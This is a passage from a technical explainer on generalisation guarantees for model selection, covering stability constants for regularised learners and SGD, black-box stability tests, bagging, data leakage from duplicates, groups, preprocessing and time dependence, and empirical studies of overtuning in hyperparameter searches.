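Three details of a typical software setup can weaken the bound on β or leave it unproved. First, many packages for support vector machines minimise half the squared weights plus C times the total loss, where C is the "cost" parameter. This is equivalent to setting λ = 1/(2nC), so the bound becomes β ≤ κ²C. With C = 1 and κ = 1, the bound is 1 at every sample size, and more data do not tighten it unless the developer lowers C as n grows. Second, the bound depends on the scale of the inputs. An email with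 200 distinct words, coded as 0 or 1 for each word, has κ² = 200. Rescaling every email to length 1 removes that factor. Third, the proof covers models without an intercept, but most packages add one by default. Bousquet and Elisseeff left open whether their analysis extends to models with an intercept.

The derivation of the ridge constant relies on the slope of the squared loss never exceeding 2B, which is true only while predictions stay between 0 and B. But the proof limits the size of predictions only to κB/√λ, which is 10 when λ = 0.01 and κ = B = 1. The slope can then reach 22 instead of 2, and the same proof gives a constant 121 times as large.

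### Constants for gradient descent

Most models are trained with stochastic gradient descent, which stops after J steps and seldom reaches the exact minimum. In *Train faster, generalize better*, Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015) compared two training runs on datasets that differ in one example. Their constants depend on L, the steepest slope of the loss with respect to the weights, and g, its largest curvature. Bao and colleagues later applied the same argument to validation data.

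- For a convex loss and step sizes of at most 2/g, β ≤ (2L²/n) × (sum of the J step sizes).
- For a strongly convex loss, whose curvature never falls below γ, and a constant step size of at most 1/g, β ≤ 2L²/(γn) however long training runs.
- For a non-convex loss between 0 and 1, with step j no larger than c/j and q = gc,

β ≤ ((1 + 1/q)/(n − 1)) × (2cL²)^(1/(q+1)) × J^(q/(q+1))

With a constant step size η and E passes over the data, J = En, so the convex bound becomes 2L²ηE, which does not depend on n. Ten passes at η = 0.1 with L = 1 give a bound of 2, whether there are a thousand emails or a billion. For the bound to fall as the data grow, the step size has to shrink. With L still 1, one pass at η = 1/√n gives 0.02 for n = 10,000.

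The strongly convex bound agrees with the constant for exact minimisation. A penalty of λ times the squared weights gives γ = 2λ, so the bound is L²/(λn). That is twice the bound of Bousquet and Elisseeff, and the factor of 2 is the usual cost of replacing an example instead of removing one. (L now includes the slope of the penalty, which adds a little.)

In the non-convex case the bound is very sensitive to q. For n = 10,000, ten passes over the data, L = 1 and c = 0.5, it is 0.014 if g = 1 and 1.8 if g = 10. Weight decay lowers g, as in the section on gradient descent. Hardt and colleagues show that dropout also lowers the bound, because it sets part of each gradient to zero and so makes each update shorter.

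### Neural networks

Steps that shrink like 1/j are rare in practice because they make training very slow. *Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Ma, Sui and colleagues, 2026) explains why the proofs need them. When the loss is not convex, the distance between the two runs can grow like the exponential of g times the sum of the step sizes. To keep that growth polynomial in J, the sum must grow no faster than ln J, so the steps must be of order 1/j. In the paper's experiment with an image classifier (ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10), steps of order 1/√j reached a higher accuracy, and sooner, than steps of order 1/j.

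Their theorem allows the larger steps for networks in which multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a power of that constant. ReLU networks have this property, and Ma and colleagues adjust the power by normalising some of the layers. Because of this property, the predicted class depends only on the direction of the weight vector, so they follow the direction and ignore the length. When the power is 3, the length shrinks during training at a rate that makes steps of order 1/√j change the direction by only order 1/j, and the old argument works again.

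The main theorem holds only under narrow conditions. Its loss is zero on every correctly classified example and is measured after rescaling the weights to length 1. The theorem also requires noisy labels and a training loss that never drops below half the lowest achievable risk. A network that fits its noisy training labels perfectly violates that last condition, and a better proof could not extend the theorem to such a network, because its training loss is near zero while its risk is not.

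Momentum, which most developers use, adds a fraction a of the previous step to each new one. *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable* (Lei, Wang and Yuan, 2026) proves that for smooth convex losses, momentum worsens stability by a factor of order 1/(1 − a)^(3/2), which is about 32 for a = 0.9 and 1,000 for a = 0.99. The paper measures the average distance between the two trained models instead of the worst case. This choice matters because earlier researchers had shown that for one accelerated method, the uniform stability constant, which measures the worst case, can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

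Two further results concern very wide networks. *Non-Asymptotic Optimization and Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gauss-Newton in Overparameterized Models* (2025) bounds uniform stability for a training method that uses curvature to choose each step. *Minimax-Optimal Generalization Bounds for Smooth Deep Neural Networks* (2026) proves that networks trained by ordinary or stochastic gradient descent reach the best possible rate for the excess risk if their width grows polynomially with n. The proof approximates the network by a kernel method, so it gives no value of β. None of these results gives a number that a developer could put into a cross-validation bound for a network of ordinary width, trained with momentum and slowly decreasing step sizes on a non-convex loss.

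### The 0-or-1 loss

Even where a constant β exists, it applies only to a particular loss. Under the 0-or-1 loss, a classifier that outputs bare labels has a β of either 0 or 1. If β is 0, swapping one training email never changes any prediction. Swapping emails one at a time can turn any training set into any other of the same size, so every training set produces the same classifier. A deterministic classifier that learns anything from its data therefore has β = 1.

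One remedy is a surrogate loss. Many classifiers compute a real number and report its sign. Bousquet and Elisseeff multiply that number by the true label (+1 or −1) to get a margin. Their loss is 1 for margins below zero, 0 for margins above a chosen width w, and falls linearly in between. If removing an example changes the classifier's real-valued output by at most β, it changes this loss by at most β/w. The surrogate is never smaller than the 0-or-1 loss, so any upper bound on its risk is also an upper bound on the error rate.

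A larger width w tightens the bound but penalises correct answers that the classifier gave with little confidence. For a support vector machine with λ = 0.1, κ = 1, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the risk exceeds the surrogate leave-one-out score by at most 0.26 when w = 1 and by at most 2.5 when w = 0.1. If the classifier gets 8% of emails wrong and another 20% right with margins spread evenly between 0 and w, the surrogate score is 0.18. Choosing w after seeing the scores is allowed, but the theorem for that case multiplies β by e, about 2.7.

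The developer can instead randomise the output. If the filter labels a message as spam with probability s and removing a training example changes s by at most β, the expected 0-or-1 loss also changes by at most β. Randomising reduces accuracy, however. On messages that are spam 90% of the time, always answering "spam" errs on 10% of them, while answering "spam" with probability 0.9 errs on 18%. Randomising only near the decision threshold loses less accuracy but gives a larger β.

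A third way out is a weaker notion of stability. Hypothesis stability, which averages the change in loss over datasets and new examples, can be small under the 0-or-1 loss. For a vote among the k nearest neighbours, Devroye and Wagner proved that it is at most

(4/n) × sqrt(k/(2π))

whatever the distribution, although the uniform constant is 1. With k = 5 and n = 10,000 this is 0.00036, and by the Chebyshev-type bound of Bousquet and Elisseeff the risk exceeds the leave-one-out score by at most 0.15 with probability 0.95. For k = 1 the same bound is 0.10, although a vote among more neighbours copes better with noisy labels. The bound is therefore a poor guide for choosing k.

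### Losses without an upper limit

Hoeffding's and McDiarmid's inequalities both need the loss to have a maximum, which squared loss and logarithmic loss do not. Suppose a model has a loss of 1,000 on one example in 10,000 and 0 on the rest. Its risk is 0.1, but about 90% of validation sets with 1,000 examples contain no bad case and give a score of exactly 0, so no calculation on those scores can reveal the problem.

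Clipping the predictions is the simplest fix. If a filter's spam probabilities stay between 0.01 and 0.99, its logarithmic loss can't exceed 4.61. Clipping the loss instead also makes the theorems apply, but they then bound the clipped risk, which is lower than the true risk. Regularisation also bounds predictions, by an amount that depends on λ. For support vector regression with targets between 0 and B, predictions can't exceed κ√(B/λ) in size, which is 10 for λ = 0.01 and 100 for λ = 0.0001 when κ = B = 1.

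Otherwise the developer has to assume something about rare large losses. Lei, in the survey of cross-validation theory, extends the results of Bousquet and Elisseeff to "sub-Weibull" losses, for which the chance of a loss above x falls at least as fast as exp(−(x/c)^a) for some positive constants a and c. The paper on momentum avoids both a maximum loss and a maximum slope, because for a smooth, non-negative loss the squared slope is at most 2g times the loss itself. For any positive number r, the average gap between risk and training loss is then at most

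(g/r) × (average training loss) + ((g + r)/2) × (average squared distance between the two models)

With g = 1 and a typical distance of 0.01, the best choice of r bounds the gap at about 0.0015 when the training loss is 0.01, and at about 0.014 when the loss is 1. The bound holds only in expectation.

### Testing a black box

A developer who finds no published constant for uniform stability cannot measure one by retraining with an example left out, because uniform stability concerns every possible dataset. Kim and Barber (2021), in *Black-box tests for algorithmic stability*, therefore study a weaker property. They define an algorithm as stable at size n if, with probability at least 1 − p, removing one training example changes its prediction on a new input by at most ε.

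Their basic test splits the labelled data into separate datasets of size n. In each one it trains with and without the last example, compares the two predictions on a fresh input, and counts the changes larger than ε. It certifies stability if the count is low enough that an unstable algorithm would pass with probability at most α. Write κ for the number of datasets (earlier in this section κ was a length) and p* for the true probability of a large change. In the cases where the test has to see no large change at all, it certifies a stable algorithm with probability

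α × ((1 − p*)/(1 − p))^κ

or 1 if the formula exceeds 1. The table gives this probability for a perfectly stable algorithm (p* = 0) when α = 0.1.

| Separate datasets of size n | p = 0.1 | p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| 22 | 1 | 0.12 |
| 230 | 1 | 1 |

Kim and Barber prove that when both inputs and outputs can take uncountably many values, as real numbers can, no black-box test that is valid for every algorithm and every distribution can exceed the formula, even with unlimited training runs. Resampling the data, simulating new emails or choosing later training sets based on earlier results would therefore not help the developer.

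The proof starts with a perfectly stable algorithm and a value that the test will never try. It changes the distribution so that this value appears in about one in 9,500 examples, and changes the training code to return a broken model whenever the value is in the training data. With n = 1,000, a training set now contains the value about 10% of the time, so the altered algorithm is unstable at p = 0.1. Unless the value comes up during the test, the results are the same as for the original algorithm. The test may pass the altered algorithm with probability at most α, so it can't pass the original much more often than that.

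The first row of the table applies to cross-validation, because the developer wants to know whether the algorithm is stable when trained on all the available emails. In that row, a perfectly stable algorithm passes the test 11% of the time and a barely unstable one passes 10% of the time. With 10,000 emails and p = 0.1, a test that always recognises perfect stability can examine training sets of at most 454 emails. Knowing that the algorithm returns only simple models, such as linear ones, barely helps, because the sabotage is in the training code.

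*Is Algorithmic Stability Testable?* (Luo and Barber, 2024) removes the requirement of uncountable data and adds a limit on computation. Let B be the total number of examples that the test may feed to the algorithm, counting repeats. The first limit is the formula above with κ replaced by B/n, so a budget equal to ten full training runs caps the probability at 0.29 for p = α = 0.1, however much data the developer has. The amount of labelled data and the total amount of data impose two more limits, which stop constraining the test only if B is large enough to try nearly every possible label or nearly every possible input, respectively. A developer with few examples can therefore certify stability only by a nearly exhaustive search, whatever the kind of data.

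For the spam filter, the limit from labelled data disappears because there are only two labels and a test can easily try both. The limit from inputs remains, since emails coded by which of 5,000 words they contain have 2^5000 possible inputs, but unlabelled emails count towards this limit and are easy to collect. Luo and Barber's theorem therefore doesn't rule out a useful test here, but the basic test isn't one, and they list closing such gaps as an open problem. They also suggest testing algorithms that are only partly unknown, such as a complicated feature extractor followed by a simple regression.

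Experiments can still refute stability. One pair of datasets on which the loss changes by 0.3 proves that β is at least 0.3.

### Bagging

The developer can build in stability instead of testing for it. Bagging trains the same algorithm on many random subsets of the data and averages the predictions. Soloff, Barber and Willett prove in *Bagging Provides Assumption-free Stability* (2023) that bagging makes any algorithm with bounded outputs stable in the sense of Kim and Barber.

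A short calculation shows the size of the effect. Suppose outputs lie between 0 and 1 and each subset contains b of the n examples, a fraction q = b/n. Training without example i means averaging only over the subsets that omit it. Those that contain it make up a fraction q of the total, so

change = q × (average output with i − average output without i)

which is at most q. For b = 100 and n = 10,000, no single email can move any prediction by more than 0.01. The average change is smaller still, because the output on a subset can't depend strongly on the presence of many different emails at once. Averaged over the choice of i, the squared change is at most

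q / (4(n − 1)(1 − q))

which gives a typical change of at most 0.0005 for b = 100 and 0.005 for b = 5,000. This holds for every dataset, every input and every algorithm.

When the loss is the absolute difference between the predicted probability and the label, the b = 100 figure is a hypothesis-stability constant. By the leave-one-out bound from the section on cross-validation, the score is then within 0.125 of the risk with probability 0.9. The developer can compute the score without further training by grading each email using only the models whose subsets omitted it.

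K-fold cross-validation removes a whole fold at a time, and *Algorithmic stability implies training-conditional coverage for distribution-free prediction methods* (2023) extends the stability result for bagging to the removal of several examples. But each bagged model sees only b examples and may be much worse than one trained on all the data. Averaging over a finite number of subsets also leaves some randomness, with a standard deviation of up to 0.016 for 1,000 subsets. And if the developer turns the averaged vote into a bare label, the 0-or-1 problem returns.

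### Duplicates and groups

Lei's survey, like nearly all of this theory, assumes independent examples from a single distribution. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to the validation error relies on this assumption, because the validation emails must be fresh draws, given the trained model. They aren't if copies of the same email appear in both the training and validation sets, because the model is then tested on emails it has already seen.

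Suppose 10% of validation emails have copies in the training set. A filter that memorises its training emails has a risk of 0.105 on fresh mail but makes no errors on the copies, so its expected validation error is 0.0945. A filter that memorises nothing has a risk of 0.100 and the same expected validation error. The developer picks the worse filter, and a larger validation set makes that mistake more likely. Barz and Denzler (2019) found that 3.3% of CIFAR-10 test images and 10% of CIFAR-100 test images had a near-copy in the training set.

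Grouped data cause a milder form of the same problem, because emails from one sender or scans of one patient resemble each other without being copies. Saeb and colleagues (2017) reviewed studies that predicted clinical outcomes from phones and wearable sensors, and found that almost half had split the data by record, so the same person could appear in both the training and test sets.

Dependence within groups can be handled by merging near-duplicates into a group and assigning whole groups to folds. The sample size in the bound is then the number of groups. If 1,000 validation emails come from 100 senders with ten emails each, the independent quantities are the 100 sender averages, and Hoeffding's limit for one model at δ = 0.05 is 0.136 instead of 0.043. Splitting by sender is right when the filter will face new senders, but it makes the score too pessimistic if nearly all future mail comes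 from senders already in the data.

### Preprocessing fitted on all the data

As the section on fixed lists mentioned, using the labels of all the emails to choose words breaks the union bound, because the candidates then depend on the validation data. Filling in missing values or rescaling inputs before splitting breaks it for the same reason.

In *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman simulated 50 examples in two equal classes, with 5,000 inputs unrelated to the class, so the true error rate of any classifier was 50%. They selected the 100 inputs most correlated with the class across all 50 examples, then cross-validated a nearest-neighbour classifier on those inputs. The average cross-validation error was 3%. With 5,000 candidates and 50 examples, chance alone gives each selected input a positive or negative correlation with the class of at least about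 0.33. These correlations also appear in the validation folds, because the examples in those folds were used in the selection.

Every fitted step should be repeated inside each fold, using only that fold's training data, so that cross-validation scores the whole pipeline. Fitting a step before the split does less damage if the step ignores the labels. For example, if an average over all N examples is subtracted from the inputs, each validation example shifts them by only about 1/N of its own value. The formal guarantee still requires splitting the data first.

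### Dependence over time

Suppose the daily volume of spam, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, has a correlation of 0.9^k between days k apart. One candidate predicts the average of the nearest days in the training data, and the other always predicts 0. Leave-one-out cross-validation trains on the days before and after each validation day, so the first candidate has an expected squared error of 0.105, compared with 1 for the second. In use, the developer must forecast ten days ahead from past days only, so the first candidate predicts the most recent day's volume. Its error is then 1.30, which is worse than always predicting 0.

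Two steps of the proof fail here. The model was trained on days next to the validation day, so it is not independent of that day, and the validation losses are not independent of each other. If losses k days apart have a correlation of 0.9^k, the average of 1,000 consecutive losses is about as noisy as the average of 53 independent ones.

Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) argued in *TESSERACT* that the same mistake, training classifiers on apps newer than the ones they were tested on, had helped inflate published scores for detecting Android malware, which were as high as 0.99 out of 1. Hart and Wehrly proved in 1986 that when cross-validation is used to choose how much to smooth a noisy curve, positively correlated errors lead it to smooth too little.

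The developer should train on the past and validate on a later period, leaving a gap between them as long as the forecast horizon, then move both windows forward and repeat. The score then estimates the right quantity, but its error bar still needs a method for dependent data, such as the bound for Markov processes mentioned in the section on fixed lists.

### Test data from another distribution

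Even if every step of its proof holds, the fixed-list bound covers only the risk on the distribution that produced the validation emails, because that risk is the mean of the validation score. If a fraction s of future mail comes from a source missing from the validation data, and the rest is unchanged, the risk on future mail can be higher by as much as s times the range of the loss. A larger validation set doesn't reduce this difference.

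Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021) measured how much accuracy falls under distribution shift in *WILDS*, a collection of benchmarks. A classifier that detects tumours in tissue slides correctly classified 93.2% of images from the hospitals that supplied its training data and 70.3% from a new hospital.

If the model will serve new hospitals, the developer should hold out whole hospitals for validation. The independent units are then hospitals, so three or four give only a rough estimate of performance at the next one. When only the mix of inputs has changed, and the same input would still get the same label, the developer can weight each validation loss by the ratio of its input's frequency in use to its frequency in the validation data. Weights of up to 5 multiply the range of the loss by 5, and Hoeffding's inequality then requires 25 times as much data for the same guarantee.

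A small labelled sample from the new source is often more useful than a large one from the old source. With 20 candidates and δ = 0.05, the gap between score and risk is at most 0.082 for 500 recent emails. For 10,000 old emails, it is at most 0.018 plus whatever the shift adds, so the recent emails give the stronger guarantee if the shift could add more than 0.064.

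## How often tuning overfits the validation data, and what reduces it

The bounds in the earlier sections limit how far tuning can mislead a developer in the worst case. Researchers have also measured how far it usually does, by looking up the test error of every setting tried in a finished search. The search never used these test errors, so they show how far the selected setting's validation error lies below its risk, and whether the search abandoned a good setting for a worse one.

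### The validation gap and overtuning

Schneider and colleagues use an example to separate the gap between validation and test error from harm done by the search. One setting has a validation error of 0.30 and a test error of 0.40, and a second has 0.20 and 0.35. The search picks the second, and a developer who reports its validation error will understate the test error by 0.15. But the search has done no harm, because the second setting also has the lower test error.

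Overtuning measures the harm from tuning. The leader is the setting with the lowest validation error so far, and overtuning is the current leader's risk minus the lowest risk of any leader so far. In the example it is zero. If the second setting had a test error of 0.42, overtuning would be 0.02, because the search would have replaced a leader with a test error of 0.40.

Overtuning occurs only when scores are wrong by different amounts. Each new leader has a lower score than the last, so if every score were too low by exactly 0.10, each new leader would also have a lower risk. Overtuning is never larger than the excess risk over the settings tried, because it compares the selected setting only with the leaders, and the best setting tried may never have been a leader.

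A chosen model's test error can far exceed its validation score even when its excess risk is modest. In the first version of their paper, Cory-Wright and Gómez simulated a regression with 50 inputs and only 10 examples, and used leave-one-out cross-validation to choose the penalty and the number of inputs to keep. The chosen model's test error was seven orders of magnitude larger than its leave-one-out score, but only 16.4% above the lowest test error of any setting.

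A search that overtunes can still find a better model than one that doesn't. Schneider and colleagues compare two searches. The first tries only one setting, which has a test error of 0.35, so it cannot overtune. The second tries ten and selects one with a test error of 0.22, although the setting that led earlier in the search had 0.20. It overtunes by 0.02 but still finds a much better model than the first. A developer judging a remedy for overtuning therefore has to look at the final test error as well as the amount of overtuning.

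According to Schneider and colleagues, Quinlan and Cameron-Jones found in 1995 that searching more exhaustively for classification rules could produce worse rules, an effect they called oversearching. Ng pointed out in 1997 that the model with the lowest validation error need not have the lowest risk, and proposed using the data to decide how far down the validation ranking to choose a model. On noisy synthetic data this beat choosing the model with the lowest validation error, but with less noise it was sometimes too cautious. Cawley and Talbot showed in 2010, also on synthetic data, that test error can rise while validation error is still falling. Their evidence from real data was more limited, and came from a kernel method that sometimes did worse with many hyperparameters to tune than with one.

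### How often searches overtune

Schneider and colleagues reanalysed seven public collections of tuning runs, covering linear models, boosted trees and neural networks. The searches they counted were all random searches or grid searches that they treated as random, so none used earlier scores to choose which configurations to try next.

To compare runs with different metrics, they divide the overtuning by any leader's largest improvement over the first setting. Suppose the first setting has a test error of 0.30, the best leader 0.20 and the final leader 0.22. The relative overtuning is 0.02/0.10 = 0.2, so the search lost a fifth of its gain. A value above 1 means that the search ended with a worse setting than it started with.

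About 60% of runs showed no overtuning. Relative overtuning was below 0.1 in about 70% of runs and above 1 in about 10%. Three features of the measurement affect how to interpret these percentages.

- They leave out 38.5% of the runs, in which no leader improved on the first setting's test performance by at least 0.001, because the division is then unstable. The omitted runs include every search whose later leaders were all worse than its first setting. The share of all searches that ended worse than they began could therefore be above 10%, or below it if most of the omitted searches simply had nothing to gain.
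- A value above 1 can stand for a tiny loss. If the best leader improved the error by only 0.002, a final leader that is 0.003 worse than the best one is enough.
- The test errors are themselves estimates. The lowest of several noisy test errors tends to be too low, so some of the mild overtuning may be noise in the test set.

Overtuning varied widely across the collections. FCNet, which holds results for 62,208 settings of a small neural network on each of four regression tasks, showed almost no overtuning, so a long search does not by itself cause it. In the collection that Schneider and colleagues studied most closely, from *Reshuffling Resampling Splits Can Improve Generalization of Hyperparameter Optimization* (Nagler, Schneider and colleagues, 2024), more than half of the runs overtuned and more than 15% ended worse than they began. The same was true of TabRepo, a large set of results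 on tabular data.

### What makes overtuning more likely

Nagler and colleagues' collection covers every combination of learning algorithm, metric, dataset size and scoring method, so their effects can be separated. It has 14,400 ordinary random searches of 500 settings each, on ten binary classification datasets cut to 500, 1,000 or 5,000 examples. Schneider and colleagues fitted one statistical model to the odds that a search has overtuned and another to the relative overtuning in the searches that did. The table converts their coefficients into factors. The baseline is an Elastic Net (a linear model with both a squared and an absolute-value penalty), scored by accuracy on a single 80/20 split of 500 examples.

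| Change from the baseline | Odds of any overtuning | Relative overtuning, where there is some |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 examples | × 0.76 | × 0.88 |
| 5,000 examples | × 0.53 | × 0.66 |
| Five-fold cross-validation | × 0.75 | × 0.73 |
| Five-fold cross-validation, repeated five times | × 0.62 | × 0.61 |
| Logarithmic loss | × 1.2 | × 0.46 |
| ROC AUC | × 2.1 | × 0.80 |
| Neural network | × 3.3 | × 3.4 |
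| XGBoost (boosted trees) | × 3.8 | × 8.8 |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | × 5.0 | × 15 |

Overtuning was more frequent but milder with ROC AUC and logarithmic loss than with accuracy. ROC AUC is the probability that a random positive example receives a higher score than a random negative one. Overtuning was probably less frequent with accuracy because accuracy on 100 validation examples changes in steps of 0.01, so many settings tie and the best setting so far is replaced less often.

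The learning algorithm had the largest effect, but the ranking of algorithms did not carry over to other collections. In two of the seven collections, gradient-boosted trees were among the most robust methods and neural networks among the least. The factor of 15 for CatBoost may also be partly due to dividing the loss by the gain from tuning. An algorithm that works well at almost any setting gains little from tuning, so any loss looks large by comparison.

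The odds also rose with the length of the search, to about 2.4 times their starting value after about 380 settings, and then levelled off. The fitted curve is a parabola, which always has a turning point, so the levelling off is better supported than the exact position of the peak.

### Selection optimism and adaptive search

Random search can overfit the validation data only through selection. Bayesian optimisation can also overfit by adapting to earlier scores. Schröder, Baratchi and van Rijn, in *Overfitting in Combined Algorithm Selection and Hyperparameter Optimization*, measured the two effects separately on 48 classification and 16 regression datasets. They ran both kinds of search 100 times on each dataset, with 250 settings per search. Each setting specified a whole pipeline, including which of 17 classifiers or 15 regression methods to use. For datasets with more than 3,000 examples,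 they used 1,000 for training, 500 for validation and the rest for testing.

To isolate the effect of adaptation, they averaged the validation gap of the setting proposed at each step over the 100 searches, whether or not that setting became the leader. In random search this average should be near zero at every step, since each score is unbiased. In Bayesian optimisation it rose as the search went on. On Adult, a binary classification dataset with about 49,000 examples, the last proposals' validation accuracy averaged 0.8 percentage points above their test accuracy. The rise was statistically significant on 25 of 29 binary datasets and 16 of 19 datasets with more classes, but only 3 of 16 regression datasets.

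The gap for the selected setting combines both sources. After 250 steps of Bayesian optimisation, it averaged 3.3 points of accuracy on the binary datasets and 2.9 on the multiclass datasets, with a median of 2.3 in both groups. On Adult, it was 2.2 points with a single split and 1.3 with ten-fold cross-validation.

More validation data did not remove the difference between Bayesian optimisation and random search. On Adult, the gap after Bayesian optimisation was 1.1 times the gap after random search with 100 validation examples and 3.3 times with 5,000, although both gaps were much smaller with 5,000. Schröder and colleagues conclude that adaptive overfitting persists on large validation sets. Part of the increase in the ratio may instead arise because Bayesian optimisation concentrates on settings nearly as good as the best one, and choosing among near-ties produces more selection optimism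 than choosing a clear winner. Despite its larger gap, Bayesian optimisation reached better test accuracy than random search.

Whether Bayesian optimisation also overtunes more than random search depends on the measure. Schneider and colleagues compared random search with two Bayesian optimisers, HEBO and SMAC3, on searches of 250 settings scored by ROC AUC. The odds of some overtuning were 9% higher with HEBO and 21% higher with SMAC3, but when overtuning occurred, it was 26% and 23% smaller relative to the improvement from tuning. In the bachelor's thesis *Meta-overfitting and Overtuning of Small Language Models Binary Classification Task Fine-tuning*, Agbaria (2026) found that Bayesian optimisation had overtuned by more than random search late in tuning. The thesis covers 480 searches of 30 settings each, for fine-tuning four language models with 2 to 33 million parameters. Agbaria measured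 overtuning in points of accuracy and did not divide by the improvement, which could explain the disagreement, because the same overtuning is smaller relative to a larger improvement. The differences were also small, and Agbaria notes that the data did not meet the assumptions of the significance test.

Much less is known about AI agents that build whole machine-learning pipelines. In Bertran and colleagues' experiments (see the section on adaptive searches), large gaps appeared only when the agents could read the validation examples.

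### Observed gaps and the fixed-list bound

The table sets the fixed-list bound on the average gap, sqrt(ln T / (2m)), beside measured averages. All of them are gaps in accuracy.

| Search | m | T | Bound | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schneider and colleagues, Elastic Net, random search | 100 | 500 | 0.176 | 0.030 |
| Schneider and colleagues, CatBoost, random search | 100 | 500 | 0.176 | 0.051 |
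| Schröder and colleagues, Adult, Bayesian optimisation | 500 | 250 | 0.074 | 0.022 |
| Agbaria, question answering (BoolQ) | 1,257 | 750 | 0.051 | 0.009 |
| Agbaria, film-review sentiment (SST-2) | 8,980 | 750 | 0.019 | 0.002 |

Agbaria's searches tried 30 settings and kept the best of up to 25 checkpoints from each training run, so T is 30 × 25 = 750. The first two observed values are fitted averages from a statistical model. They are slightly lower than the gap for the model that produced the score, because Schneider and colleagues retrained the selected model on all the data before testing it.

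The bound is between three and ten times the observed gap. On Adult, the bound is 0.074 and the observed gap is 0.022. With independent errors and a true accuracy of 0.85 each, 250 classifiers would produce an average gap of about 0.045. One would expect a smaller gap when the classifiers make many of the same errors and some are clearly better than others.

Strictly, the bound does not cover Bayesian optimisation. The bound that does cover it counts the possible histories of exact scores, and it exceeds 1 for 250 settings and 500 validation examples. So the search behaved far more like a search over a fixed list than like the worst case for adaptive searches.

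The excess risk is smaller still. In the Elastic Net searches, the selected setting was on average 0.011 worse than the best of the 500 tried. The 0.176 in the table is also an upper bound on the expected excess risk, and it is about 16 times the observed average.

### More folds

Averaging over more validation examples makes each score less noisy, so a worse setting is less likely to outscore a better one by luck. The next table gives Schneider and colleagues' fitted averages for the baseline case of 500 examples.

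| Scoring method | Training runs per setting | Validation gap | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single 80/20 split | 1 | 0.030 | 0.011 |
| Five random 80/20 splits | 5 | 0.013 | 0.0054 |
| Five-fold cross-validation | 5 | 0.010 | 0.0050 |
| Five-fold cross-validation, repeated five times | 25 | 0.002 | 0.0035 |

Increasing the number of training runs per setting from one to five halves the excess risk, while increasing it from five to 25 lowers the risk by only another 0.0015. The fitted model has no interactions, so its estimated reductions are the same for every algorithm and sample size. For small datasets, cross-validation is still the best-supported way to reduce this overfitting.

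Schneider and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which Lévesque tuned support vector machines on 118 datasets. Lévesque found that holding back a separate set of examples to choose among the leading configurations made the final models worse, because it left less data for the search.

### Reshuffled splits

With a single split, developers normally score every setting on the same validation examples. Nagler and colleagues studied reshuffling, which gives each setting its own random split. They model the error in each score as random noise and show that, for large samples, reshuffling leaves the variance of each score unchanged but multiplies the covariance between the scores of two settings by α, the fraction of the data used for validation. With an 80/20 split, the covariance falls to a fifth of its value under a shared split.

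Scoring each setting on different validation data can help a search that tries hundreds of settings, even though it makes any two settings harder to compare. Two spam filters scored on the same emails share much of their noise, which cancels in the comparison. But shared noise can also mislead the search. Suppose the fixed validation emails happen to suit strong regularisation. Every value of the regularisation strength λ near the true optimum then scores worse than it should, and trying more values there doesn't help. If each λ is scored on different emails, some of the values near the optimum will get lucky scores, and one of them can win. Nagler and colleagues call this a hedge against a whole region of good settings losing to a region of bad ones.

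Reshuffling helps when the risk changes slowly around the optimum and the noise differs between distant settings. It hurts when the noise is nearly the same everywhere, because the validation scores are then roughly the true risks plus a constant, and a fixed split ranks the settings almost perfectly. Nagler and colleagues found this pattern in simulations of a single hyperparameter with a quadratic risk curve, run 10,000 times for each combination of curvature and correlation.

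They also prove a bound on the expected excess risk, with one term that reshuffling makes worse and one that it improves. The harmful term has a factor of 48 and the helpful one a factor of 1. For 500 evenly spaced settings of one hyperparameter, with the noise, curvature and correlation constants all equal to 1, reshuffling an 80/20 split raises the bound from about 78 to about 143. The theorem explains how reshuffling can help, but it does not prove a benefit at realistic sizes.

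The measured effect of reshuffling depends on the scoring method. For K-fold cross-validation, the theory predicts almost no effect, because every example is used for validation once however the folds are drawn. Schneider and colleagues found that reshuffling raised the odds of overtuning by about 4% across all their scoring methods and metrics. For a single split scored by ROC AUC, it reduced the odds by 23%, relative overtuning by 24%, and excess risk by 0.0057. In Nagler and colleagues' benchmark, a reshuffled single split often matched five-fold cross-validation on test data with a fifth of the training runs.

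In that same case of a single split and ROC AUC, reshuffling increased the validation gap by 0.055. When scores vary independently, the search has more chances to pick a setting that scored well by luck, as with the coin-tossing classifiers. Reshuffling therefore improves the model but makes its validation score less trustworthy. For accuracy and a fixed list of settings, the union bound still holds, because each setting is scored on examples not used to train it.

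### Stopping the search early

If overtuning grows with the length of the search, stopping earlier should reduce it. In 2022, Makarova and colleagues proposed a stopping rule for Bayesian optimisation. The optimiser's statistical model gives an upper limit on how much another setting could plausibly improve the validation error. The search stops when that limit falls below the estimated standard deviation of the cross-validation score of the best setting so far, because any remaining improvement would be too small to distinguish from noise. According to Schneider and colleagues' summary of the results, the rule saved many training runs but made test performance slightly worse. In an earlier version of the paper from 2021, which covered 19 datasets, long searches often increased the test error of Elastic Net models.

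Schneider and colleagues tested the early-stopping rule on HEBO with five-fold cross-validation and ROC AUC. In cases with overtuning, early stopping reduced its relative size by 24%. They consider this benefit small and suggest that this is because stopping may end the search before it finds settings that really are better, and because the rule needs a standard deviation that no method can estimate without bias for every distribution. Five-fold cross-validation had also already removed much of the overtuning. The rule's main advantage is therefore the computation it saves.

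### Adding a stability penalty

Cory-Wright and Gómez minimise the cross-validation score plus a weight times the measured instability (described in the section on stable training algorithms). The first version of their paper reported that this reduced test error by about 4% on average for both sparse regression and decision trees. It reported no improvement for XGBoost, where the method chose the same hyperparameters as ordinary cross-validation in 91.5% of cases. A later version reports average reductions of 5.6% for sparse regression and 6.8% for decision trees, and leaves out XGBoost.

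The results for each type of data changed more between versions than the averages did. For sparse regression, the first version reported a 10.0% improvement on the nine datasets with more examples than inputs and a 5.9% deterioration on the four with fewer. The later version, which adds another penalty to the regression, reports improvements of 3.2% and 10.7% respectively. The result on those four datasets changed sign, so it depends heavily on the details of the setup.

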